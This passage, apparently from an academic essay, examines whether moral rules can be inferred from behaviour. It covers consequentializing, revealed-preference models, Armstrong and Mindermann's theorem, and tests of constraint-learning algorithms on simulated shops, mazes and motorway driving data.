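Philosophers can also make a consequentialist refuse to steal in the case with the alarm, using a method called consequentializing. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to count whatever is relevant about an act under a theory as one of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist version treats a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a negative weight that nothing else can offset. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar treatment of lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. Ruth's rule then becomes a penalty like Peter's, but infinitely large.

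Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that a ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdicts of any plausible non-consequentialist theory. The most direct way is to rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. The ranking usually has to vary from person to person. For example, Abe must prefer that other people break two promises rather than that he break one himself, but a bystander need not share this preference.

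The ranking may also have to vary over time. Some philosophers think it can be wrong to break a rule once even to stop yourself from breaking it more often later. If Peter expected to steal twice next week unless he stole today, his penalty of 10 for each theft would favour stealing today. A ranking that rules this out has to give today's theft a special weight that it loses tomorrow.

Dreier concludes that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. He thinks two theories that agree about which acts are right in every possible situation are the same view in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If he is right, saying that Ruth follows a rule and saying that she ranks outcomes would be two ways of describing the same thing.

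Brown replies that some theories can't be rewritten in this way. Let *R*ᵢ(*A*) be the outcomes person *i* may choose from a menu *A*. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible outcomes, the same for everyone, such that *R*ᵢ(*A*) always consists of the best outcomes on the menu. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions.

The first condition is agent neutrality, *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*), which requires the same menu to have the same right answers for everyone. Ruth's rule violates this condition. Suppose Ruth steals in one outcome and Peter steals in the other. If each person must avoid stealing, Ruth must choose the outcome in which Peter steals, and Peter must choose the one in which Ruth steals.

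Brown also requires that *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty, so that nobody faces a choice in which every option is wrong. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate this condition, because a person may be unable to obey one without breaking another.

The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, *y* is wrong on every menu that includes *x*. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent of the well-being in the best available one. On a menu of outcomes worth 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so the outcome worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an outcome worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80 and both are right, which violates dominance.

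One response is to let each person have a different ranking. Brown objects that many sets of rankings would then fit the same verdicts, so there would no longer be a single thing that everyone ought to maximise. This objection is serious if consequentialism means maximising one common good, but philosophers who accept personal rankings have already given up that idea and can reject his definition. Whether every theory can be rewritten in consequentialist terms therefore depends largely on how much freedom the rewriter is allowed.

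For someone watching shoppers, Ruth's rule and an infinite penalty on her own thefts are two ways of writing the same thing. Hanna's view differs in substance, because she steals the honey to stop the thieves and Ruth doesn't. A robot that acted on Hanna's values would also steal it. On the consequentialist reading of people's honesty, they count a theft's effects on everyone. This reading is close to Hanna's view and predicts different behaviour from Ruth's. It becomes indistinguishable from the deontological reading only if we stretch "consequences" to include a special aversion to one's own acts.

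Two theories can agree about which acts are right but differ about why. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong, so a consequentialist who says it is wrong because broken promises are bad has the explanation backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two views that both tell people to produce as much pleasure as possible, one because this has the best outcome and the other because God wills it. If believers in the second view came to think that God wanted them to torture children, they would have to accept that torture was right, but believers in the first would not. People who explain the same verdicts differently can therefore act differently when their beliefs change, but an observer would have to know their new beliefs to infer the explanation from their conduct.

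### Constraints and preferences

Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they choose. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He imagines a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host made her sit in it, but she won't rush to take it herself.

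Sen describes such restraint as a choice in two steps. The person first selects the options she regards as permissible, *K*(*S*), from the full menu *S*, and then chooses the one she likes best of these. Constraint inference has the same form, since the demonstrator chooses from *A*ₛ(*C*), the acts that remain once the forbidden ones are removed. We could reproduce the guest's choices without *K* by inventing a preference ranking that puts every permissible option above the rest, but that ranking would place the hard chair above the comfortable one, even though she would much rather have the comfortable one.

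Her delight at being given the chair suggests a way to distinguish restraint from lack of desire. Ruth would be happy to receive the watch as a present, but a customer who dislikes watches would not. In ordinary shops, free samples provide a little evidence of this kind. If a customer takes every free spoonful of honey but never steals a jar, we at least know that she likes honey.

Some forms of restraint also depend on which other options are available. A polite guest takes a biscuit from a full plate but leaves the last one. Fixed values for eating a biscuit and going without cannot produce both choices, which together violate Brown's dominance condition. A Markov model can represent the rule only if its states record how many biscuits are left, just as they must record payment to represent theft.

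*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws a related distinction between goodness, which comes in degrees, and rightness, which does not. Rewards also come in degrees, so they suit Hanna's weighing of harms better than Ruth's rule. An algorithm can imitate Ruth by attaching an enormous penalty to theft, but Ruth does not see theft as merely a heavily penalised way to get honey.

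### Avoidance without morality

Peter's penalty of 10 could come from his conscience, but it could equally be a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, the punishment in the simulated shop that Arnold and colleagues describe. He would do the same thing in all three situations whether he felt guilty or feared punishment. To tell which motive he had, we would have to remove the risk of punishment, and he would have to believe that we had.

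Habit can look like a hard prohibition. A woman who has paid at the same till every week for thirty years may pay for the watch without comparing its price with its value. She would behave exactly like Ruth, at least until something made her stop and think. A customer who had never thought of stealing would also behave like Ruth. The ratio of 150 to 1 in favour of Ruth's rule therefore applies only to a shopper who noticed that she could steal the watch.

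In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) drop economists' usual assumption that people consider every option open to them. In their model, a person chooses the best option from those she pays attention to, written Γ(*S*) for a menu *S*. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) describe the model as a preference ranking combined with an "attention filter". The filter must satisfy the condition that removing an option the person overlooks doesn't change what she notices. In symbols, if *x* is not in Γ(*S*), then Γ(*S* without *x*) = Γ(*S*).

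This condition sometimes lets an observer infer what a person noticed from what she chose. Suppose a diner orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and lobster, but orders steak when the lobster is unavailable. If she had overlooked the lobster, removing it could not have changed her order. So she must have noticed it, and since she ordered the fish, she must have preferred it to the lobster.

Honest shoppers rarely provide evidence of this kind. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer can learn nothing about her preferences from the model. A customer who pays for her honey whether or not she could steal it is perfectly consistent. Her choices fit the model whether she considered stealing and rejected it or never thought of it.

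A customer may not consider stealing because she was raised never to think of it. It would be odd to say that she has no rule against it. But on film she looks the same as a customer who didn't notice that the exit was unguarded.

These differences affect how we judge people even when they do the right thing. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone must choose between buying a plane ticket and donating the money to Doctors Without Borders. A person who donates because people are dying responds to the situation as they should. Someone who donates to look good makes the same donation, but Knoks and Slavkovik say this person does not get things right.

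### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

All these explanations assume that people tend to choose what they want, perhaps with some mistakes or oversights. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including all their biases and limitations. If π is a complete account of what the person would do in every state, the pair (*p*, *R*) explains it when

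*p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner that makes this equation true. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Ruth's honest behaviour can therefore be compatible with a reward function that favours theft, if her planner ignores the reward.

More film would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows everything the person would do, including what Ruth would do about the watch and the alarm. Those two situations distinguish her from Peter and Hanna only because we assumed that all three shoppers pursue their goals competently.

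The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. A shopper with a passion for theft that never affects her behaviour seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that this doesn't help. They give three peculiar explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to Ruth, these are:

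- She wants nothing at all and pays for things automatically.
- At every moment, what she wants is to do exactly what she is doing.
- At every moment, she does the thing she wants least.

The argument that these are about as simple as any explanation can be has two steps. Any planner and reward that explain Ruth's behaviour can be used to compute that behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. And each of the peculiar explanations needs only a program for the behaviour plus a few more lines. If *K* stands for the length of the shortest program and *c* for a small constant, then

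*K*(peculiar explanation) ≤ *K*(any other explanation) + *c*.

Choosing the simplest explanation of Ruth's behaviour can't even settle whether she is for or against theft. The sensible explanation is that she dislikes stealing and is good at getting what she wants. Another is that all her likes and dislikes are the reverse of these, and she is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is only a few lines longer.

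Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation would be much longer than the peculiar ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, unlike the inequality above, which is a theorem. The theorem depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest.

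The result matters little to someone who only wants to predict Ruth's behaviour, because every explanation that fits π makes the same predictions. It matters a great deal if a machine is meant to serve her goals in ways she could not. For example, a machine that concluded she loved stealing but was very bad at it might steal on her behalf.

Constraint inference avoids this problem by fixing the planner, a model of how people pursue their goals, in advance, usually along with the reward. For example, an algorithm may assume that people are more likely to choose actions that earn them more, rather than learn this from their behaviour. Without some such assumption, even a hard prohibition could be part of the planner and not one of the person's values. A man who never flies may believe that flying is wrong, or he may have a fear of flying that he might gladly be rid of. If he pays for a course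 to overcome his fear, most people would conclude that he has no principle against flying, but they would be relying on an assumption about how people pursue their goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of these assumptions. The task is to find a few that rule out the peculiar explanations but still leave something to be learned from behaviour.

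### From what people avoid to what is wrong

Even if an observer overcomes all these difficulties and establishes that nearly everyone in a society refuses to do something because they think it is immoral, the act may not be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, many white people in the American South refused to eat at the same table as Black people, and they paid for separate dining rooms to avoid it. Spending money to avoid an act is strong evidence of a rule against it, so an algorithm could easily have learned this unjust rule.

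Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson object to the idea that AI systems could get their values by observing people. They regard inferring what is right from what people value as a form of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving an "ought" from an "is", and argue that a system also needs ethical principles that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument about "is" and "ought", but the theorem concerns an earlier step, from what a person does to what that person values. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, similarly separates the technical problem of encoding values in a machine from the question of which values are correct. A better constraint-learning algorithm would help with the technical problem, but it could have encoded the rule segregating the dining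 room as faithfully as the rule against theft.

The best reply is that widespread avoidance of an act is evidence that the act is wrong, though further facts can outweigh or cancel that evidence. If nobody in a village eats a certain mushroom, a visitor has good reason to leave it alone, even though the villagers may just be superstitious. Similarly, people who have lived together for generations may have learned something about which acts are wrong.

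If, for example, people widely avoided 90 per cent of wrong acts and 30 per cent of permissible ones, learning that they avoid an act would triple the odds that it is wrong. Someone who started out undecided would become 75 per cent confident. But we couldn't get those percentages from film, because we would need to know which acts are wrong before we could count how many of them people avoid. The reply therefore needs a moral assumption too, the fairly modest one that people recognise wrong acts more reliably than chance.

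The strength of this evidence depends on who avoids the act and why. White southerners' avoidance of eating with Black people was poor evidence that doing so was wrong, because white southerners benefited from segregation and the people it harmed objected to it. Agreement between people with different interests and traditions would be stronger evidence. If Ruth pays for her shopping because she believes stealing is wrong, her behaviour adds to the evidence that it is, but it doesn't if she pays because she is afraid of the store detective.

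## Tests with simulated demonstrators whose rules are known

Researchers can test a constraint-learning algorithm on demonstrations from a simulated customer, a program written to obey known rules. They compare the rules the algorithm infers with the true ones and count how many it inferred wrongly and how many it missed. They can't do this with film of a real shop, because nobody can check whether a real customer follows a rule against stealing or merely fears the store detective.

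These tests are limited because simulated demonstrators tend to meet assumptions that people violate. They pursue a goal that the modeller wrote down, usually competently, and only the rule restricts what they do. A method can therefore succeed in these tests and still fail with people, though one that fails them is unlikely to do better with people.

### Learning rewards from rule-followers

Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shop in which they expect a learner to pick up stealing from thieves. They don't report running such a learner, so the shop is closer to a thought experiment than a test. Its state records whether the agent has bought the trinket, so a learner could express a rule against theft. The problem is that the demonstrators steal, and constraint inference would not solve it, because it treats anything that appears in the demonstrations as permitted.

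In Arnold and colleagues' other example, the demonstrators behave perfectly. The example is abstract and has three states, but it can be pictured as a watchman who paces between the two ends of a corridor, passing through a room in the middle. If he came from the left he must go on to the right, and vice versa. Arnold and colleagues show that no reward can teach this norm if the state records only where the agent is. For any such reward, there is a best plan that assigns one action to each state. In the middle room that plan always turns the same way, so it breaks the norm half the time. Tossing a coin there does no better on average.

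Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the problem experimentally in a moral setting. A robot looks after an ill person and should provide care if and only if the person currently wants it. At each step, there is a 10 per cent chance that the person signals consent and a 10 per cent chance that they signal its withdrawal, so on about four steps in five there is no signal and the robot must rely on the last one. The state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot provided care at the previous step, which makes six states.

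In each of 500 trials, a program that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned a reward from them. In every trial, the robot that followed the learned reward either gave care without consent or withheld care that the person wanted on between 30 and 70 per cent of steps, compared with about half for a robot choosing at random.

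Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing history, since the state leaves out what the person currently wants. Their description suggests that the learner failed because it attached rewards only to states. The state contains everything the robot needs to keep the norm perfectly, which it could do by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. But the next signal arrives at random whatever the robot does, so its action affects only whether the next state shows that it has just given care. A reward on states therefore favours giving care always or never, and either policy is wrong about half the time. A reward on combinations of states and actions could have favoured the right policy. The corridor is better evidence that some norms require memory, while the care robot mainly shows how much depends on which features a learner may reward.

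### Norms in temporal logic

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer a method they call norm inference, which looks for an explicit rule instead of a reward. It writes rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language, G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", and *a* U *b* means that *b* eventually happens and *a* holds until then. Half of the consent norm is

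G( consent given → (X care) U consent withdrawn ).

After the person consents, the rule requires care at every step until they withdraw consent, and it forbids care from each withdrawal until the next consent.

The algorithm translates a formula like this into an automaton, a simple machine that stores whatever part of the past the formula depends on. Here it stores only whether the last signal was a yes or a no. Adding this information to the state gives a larger model in which the right action depends only on the current state.

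To judge whether a formula fits the demonstrations, the algorithm calculates a violation cost. This is the smallest number of steps that would have to be struck from the record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A candidate norm φ then receives the score

Score(φ) = Viol(φ, observed behaviour) − Viol(φ, random behaviour).

The search starts with many candidate formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters them to find short formulas with low scores.

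The subtraction plays a similar role to the expected rate in constraint inference, because a rule that random behaviour would satisfy scores close to zero. But the random agent used for comparison has no aims. A shopper who moved at random would keep walking into shelves, so "never walk into a shelf" would score highly on film of ordinary customers, who avoid the shelves because they want to get round the shop. The method doesn't require the reward as an input, but this means that competent pursuit of a goal can be misclassified as obedience to a rule.

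Kasenberg and colleagues also tested norm inference on agents that followed no norms. They placed the agents in a grid of 16 squares, gave each square a random reward and let the agents maximise their reward. In 50 trials, norm inference still produced norms, and agents that obeyed those norms often earned nearly as much as the demonstrators. Kasenberg and colleagues count this in the method's favour and compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the agents, but the experiment counts against the method if the aim is to find out whether they follow a norm.

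Kasenberg and colleagues accept that reward learning would work for the care robot if the designer added the person's current wish to the state. But they point out that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter for a norm the robot hasn't learned yet. Knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Designers could avoid the choice by recording the entire past, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. They could also let the algorithm extend the state as it learns, as norm inference does with its automaton.

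The reply has some force, but norm inference also depends on the designer's foresight. It can build formulas only from the propositions it is given, which in this example included "consent given" and "consent withdrawn". The automaton can determine that the last signal matters, but the designer must first specify which events count as signals. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also say that norm inference could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time, and they report no run in which it did.

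### Cures for too many rules

Constraint learners tend to forbid whatever the demonstrators didn't do, which is the opposite weakness to missing a norm. Kim and colleagues' remedy was to use demonstrations of many different tasks, which they tested with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators were constrained not to and went round them. The learner was given the goal of each task, which was to get close to a particular square, and had to infer where the walls were.

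All ten tasks ended in the right-hand column of the maze. The published maps divide the maze into 100 squares, 36 of them wall, and round the learner's output for each square to "forbidden" or "permitted". The results below come from counting the squares on those maps.

| Demonstrations | Wall squares found, out of 36 | Open squares wrongly forbidden, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
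| Ten tasks learned separately, answers averaged | 36 | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, strictest answer kept | 36 | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 36 | 0 |

The walls that the single-task learner wrongly inferred would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Combining ten separate learners afterwards did not help, because each had already forbidden squares of no use for its own task. The joint learner had to find one set of walls consistent with all ten demonstrators, so it could not forbid a square that any of them had crossed. Kim and colleagues say it approximately recovered the true walls, though the rounding may hide small errors.

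In a shop, this would mean filming customers with different shopping lists. But no shopping list makes it useful to hit a stranger, so filming customers with more lists would neither confirm nor remove a rule against it.

An algorithm may infer prohibitions that don't exist even when its demonstrators have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* reports a test on a grid of 36 squares with two types of demonstrator, one that likes walking on grass and one that likes rocks, neither of which can enter water. From 20 unlabelled paths, ten of each type, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also forbade several ordinary squares that neither type had visited, including one near the top right. Both types started in the same corner and headed for the same goal, so neither had a reason to enter some parts of the grid.

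In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little deliberately adopt this excess of caution. Their learner watches agents in a simulated supermarket. If every agent it sees in a given state takes the same action, it treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It assumes any action it hasn't seen in that state is forbidden, unless it has evidence or instructions to the contrary. Scheutz and Little concede that an action the learner takes to be forbidden might just be "suboptimal".

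The first test used the task of walking to the shopping baskets. The shop has 437 positions, and 88 of them are either inaccessible or goals. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner inferred an obligatory action in 278 of the remaining 349 positions, or 80 per cent. Almost all of these supposed obligations must be steps on a short route to the baskets. If every customer turns left at the bread on the way there, the learner classifies turning left at the bread as obligatory.

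Restricting an agent to the observed actions helped it complete the task. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The restricted agent also committed no violations. A learner that copies well-behaved agents closely enough will behave well too, as long as nothing unexpected happens. Scheutz and Little point out that if actions sometimes had random results, the agent could end up in a state it had never seen, without having learned how to get out.

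Scheutz and Little also tried to extract more general rules from complete shopping trips. They compared two trips with different shopping lists, found places both shoppers had visited, and looked at what changed between one shared place and the next. The learner concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. The duty to pay is real, but a customer who leaves with an empty basket has done nothing wrong. The learner gives paying and putting food in the basket the same status because every observed shopper did both.

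The demonstrators' motives also limit what this test can show about learning duties. Scheutz and Little produced the demonstrators for the basket task by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and penalties of 1 for each step and 50 for each norm violation. These agents had no rules. Like Peter in the honey example, they had a penalty that a large enough gain could have outweighed, but the learner represented their behaviour as obligation.

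### Penalties that pass for rules

A learner designed to find constraints may still be unable to tell penalties from rules. Many constraint-learning methods search for behaviour that maximises *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost of breaking the constraint and λ is a multiplier that the methods raise until the behaviour respects the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the multiplier is necessary when the cost has to be learned.

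The learner provably doesn't need a separate multiplier on the cost if it can choose any positive multiple of any cost it can represent. A cost of 2 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 1, so the learner can include the multiplier in the cost. Under some further conditions on the rewards and policies, constraint inference becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner already knows part of the reward.

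Hugessen and colleagues then compared the methods on five simulated robots, which mostly had to stay out of certain areas. They measured how much reward each learned policy earned before its first violation and how often it broke a constraint. Their basic version of reward learning committed fewer violations than an established constraint-learning method on three of four summary statistics. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and committed fewer violations on three. Hugessen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of method used different reinforcement learning algorithms and that results varied widely between runs, so the experiment does not prove that reward learning is better in general.

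These scores measure what the trained robots did, not whether the learned function had the right shape. They also could not show whether the demonstrators followed a rule or weighed a penalty. The theorem explains why demonstrations of a single task may not settle that question either, because a sufficiently large penalty describes how both Ruth and Peter behave while buying honey.

Hugessen and colleagues note that an engineer can still use the learned function as a constraint in a new task, but must find a new multiplier for it. This is convenient in robotics, where an engineer who wants a robot to stay out of an area can raise the multiplier until it does. With a moral prohibition, however, the multiplier determines whether Peter steals the watch. Someone who applies his learned penalty as a hard constraint in a new shop is treating him as if he were Ruth, without evidence that he would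 resist the greater temptation.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) aimed from the start to learn penalties. They assume that the demonstrator's true reward is the known reward minus an unknown penalty, which their algorithm estimates for each state, action and colour of square. They tested it on 81-square grids like the one Scobee and Sastry used. A straight move reduced the reward by 4, reaching the goal added 10, and breaking any constraint subtracted 50.

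To compare their results with a method that finds hard constraints, they had to convert penalties into rules. They did this with the formula

*P*(constraint) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* − σ)/σ)),

where *w* is the learned penalty and σ measures how widely the rewards vary. Counting anything above a probability of 0.6 as a rule worked best. This means that a penalty becomes a hard constraint once it exceeds about 1.4σ. With that threshold, the method matched or improved on Scobee and Sastry's results, and it also worked when 10 per cent of actions failed at random.

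The threshold makes a rule just a big penalty. The grids could not have revealed the difference between such a penalty and an absolute rule. A penalty of 50 outweighs twelve straight moves, and very few detours on a grid of that size are so long, so demonstrators with this penalty would almost always behave as if the rule were absolute. A better test would give some of them a shortcut worth 60 and see whether the learner could predict which ones would take it.

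Glazier and colleagues scored only false positives, the constraints the algorithm inferred that did not exist. They did not count missed constraints, because forbidden squares might lie in a corner that no sensible path goes near, and no algorithm could detect those from the demonstrations. This is fair to the algorithm, but a test of moral learning that used the same scoring would not penalise a learner for never finding a rule against poisoning the water.

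The penalties do transfer well. Glazier and colleagues used what the algorithm had learned on one grid as the starting point for another, where the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares had all moved. Across 50 new grids, the algorithm on average learned faster and earned higher rewards than when it started from nothing. A penalty for entering blue squares can carry over because it depends on colour, not position.

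### Exceptions and silly rules

Moral rules can also conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) presents a learner that can revise a rule when it encounters an exception. One part infers general rules in a logical language that people can read. Another part learns how to act under penalties derived from those rules. The size of each penalty depends on when the system learned the rule, so later rules can override earlier ones. For example, a car might first learn never to cross a solid line, then learn from other drivers that it may do so to get around a broken-down vehicle.

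Deane and Ray report that in a simulated traffic domain their system learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods, and that it could also learn rules with exceptions. This brings constraint learning closer to ordinary morality, in which a person may break a promise to save a life. But the system gives priority to rules it learns later, which works when it learns a rule before its exceptions. This would work poorly if the system saw rare emergencies first, or if it learned a trivial rule of etiquette after an important rule against harming people.

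Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket checks for twelve kinds of norm violation, including shoplifting, stealing another player's cart, leaving through the entrance, returning food to the wrong shelf and walking into a wall. Most people would put these in very different categories, but a learner trained only on well-behaved shoppers gets no examples of any of them.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules from "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They simulated communities whose members are unsure whether other people will enforce the rules. Silly rules made these communities more robust and helped them adapt when confidence in the rules was shaken. Seeing someone enforce a rule about dress, for example, is evidence that people in the community enforce rules at all, and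 this evidence is easy to obtain.

If real communities work this way, a learner should allow for many arbitrary rules and not treat them as noise. The amount of evidence for a rule depends on how tempting it is to break, not on how serious it is, so a learner that ranked rules by confidence could put a dress code above the rule against poisoning a reservoir. It would then break the more serious rule when the two conflicted.

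Observing that people keep both rules does not show which is more important. Demonstrations in which someone has to choose between them would be more useful, as would information about how people react to violations. Standard constraint inference uses only the demonstrators' own states and actions, and it usually assumes that everyone obeys the rules, which leaves no violations for people to react to.

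### Where the temptation comes from

All the constraint learners must estimate what the demonstrators would have done without the rule. Some methods let an agent explore, which means breaking the unknown rule in a simulator or in the world. Others use existing recordings of agents that may have broken it. Zhang and colleagues instead use the demonstrations to learn how actions change the state in situations close to those demonstrated, and use this model to compute slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward. As in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, this higher-reward behaviour then serves as an artificial example of breaking the rule.

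They combine these examples with the conditions that the best permitted choice must satisfy, including complementary slackness. They report that in simulations this gave safer behaviour and needed less data than the best existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. Given film of a customer paying for honey, the algorithm could compute that pocketing the jar would have saved money, and mark that act as forbidden. Like the older methods, it can mistake a preference for a rule if the reward leaves that preference out. It also generates no examples of acts that would not have increased the reward, such as hitting a stranger.

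Kim and colleagues state what is needed to recover a constraint fully from demonstrations. In a world with a finite number of states and actions, their result requires as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. With 100 states and 5 actions, that is 500 demonstrators. Each must pursue a different known reward as well as the constraint allows, and each must be able to earn more by breaking the constraint. None may behave like a mixture of the others.

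Kim and colleagues consider this too strict to require in practice, and they prove a weaker guarantee. If the learner sees enough tasks drawn at random, and later tasks come from the same source, its behaviour will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators' on average. That is a sensible standard for a household robot, but it allows a learner to miss a rule that matters in only one task in a million, because missing it hardly affects the average.

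The successful recoveries in these simulations loosely fit the stricter condition. In the maze, for example, the straight line to the goal often runs through a wall, and the learner is given the robot's goal. The modeller thus supplied both the incentive to break the rule and the information about how strong it was. To recover a rule against poisoning the water in the same way, a modeller would have to simulate the waterworks engineer being offered a fortune to do it, and give the learner the value she placed on the money.

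## Tests on recorded human behaviour

Recordings of human behaviour don't include a list of the rules people were following, so researchers need another way to check the rules an algorithm infers. One way is to start with a limit that anyone can see.

### Walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, with an obstacle on the floor between the two points. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and turned each walk into a sequence of cells. They took the reward function from walks across the empty space and used the same stopping threshold as in the simulated grid.

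The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the cells the obstacle covered, although anyone who avoided the marked cells would rarely have entered the missed ones. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold might have found the missed cells but, as in the grid, could also have marked more cells wrongly. With so few walkers, some permitted cells are likely to look forbidden by chance.

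Conditions were otherwise favourable. The obstacle lay where people wanted to walk, so it had a large effect on their paths. If half of them would otherwise have crossed that spot, 16 walks that avoid it favour a constraint by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1. Scobee and Sastry could also use the unobstructed walks to measure what people do without the constraint, rather than guess. But the volunteers were avoiding an object, which people do without needing a rule, so the experiment shows only that the method can cope with the untidiness of human movement.

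### Speed and distance on the motorway

Driving involves real norms, and researchers have plenty of recordings of it. The HighD dataset consists of drone footage of traffic on German motorways. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses this footage, but its demonstrations come from a trained artificial driver rather than from humans, because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into 3,041 scenes and replaced one randomly chosen car in a scene with the artificial driver, while the vehicles around it followed their recorded paths.

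Liu and colleagues therefore set the limits themselves. In one test the artificial driver had to stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and in another it had to keep at least 20 metres from other cars. They then gave recordings of this driver to four constraint-learning methods. New drivers trained with the learned constraints broke the speed limit in 14 to 33 per cent of test runs and the distance limit in 19 to 41 per cent. The method with the fewest violations also had the lowest rewards, and its car left the road far more often than the others. It may have had fewer violations partly because its car crashed before it could exceed the speed limit.

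Liu and colleagues first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the law in most countries. But the artificial driver started each scene at a speed taken from the recordings, and in many scenes this was already above the limit. They also tried a minimum distance of 60 metres, which matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front at HighD's average speed of about 30 metres per second. Even artificial drivers that were given this rule kept leaving the road to preserve the gap. Liu and colleagues settled on 20 metres, which is only two-thirds of a second at that speed and which most driving instructors would call tailgating.

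Liu and colleagues left out every run in which the artificial driver broke the limit, so all the motorway demonstrations obeyed it. They tested imperfect demonstrations only on simulated robots, where the learned behaviour broke the constraint more often as the share of imperfect demonstrations rose. Researchers could not filter footage of human drivers in the same way unless they already knew the limit.

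*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* instead learns a soft constraint, which some journeys may break. The paper applies this method and two older ones to a driving task based on HighD, without setting a limit in advance. All three methods inferred that drivers must leave a longer gap at higher speeds, equal to roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds of travel. The table compares these gaps with the two-second advice and the limit that Liu and colleagues chose.

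| Speed | Gap inferred by the paper's method | Gap inferred by the two older methods | Two-second advice | Limit in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 60–80 m | 60–80 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| About 144 km/h | 125–150 m | 160–180 m | 80 m | 20 m |

The paper gives no error score for these results. The inferred gaps are much longer than the advised ones, possibly because drivers on quiet roads have long gaps ahead without trying to keep them. The two older methods also marked some very long gaps as forbidden, although following at a long distance endangers nobody. Their constraints ruled out more of the demonstrated driving than those of the paper's own method, which is a reason to prefer the newer method but doesn't show that its answer is right.

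The same paper describes a test on lane changes that used a second set of German recordings. The constraint limited how fast a car may move sideways at a given distance from its new lane. The researchers judged from plots that their own method had found a reasonable constraint and the older methods had not. This check works for driving because most adults have some idea of what a safe lane change looks like. Using it on moral rules would require the moral knowledge that the algorithm was supposed to supply.

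### Rules that people can read

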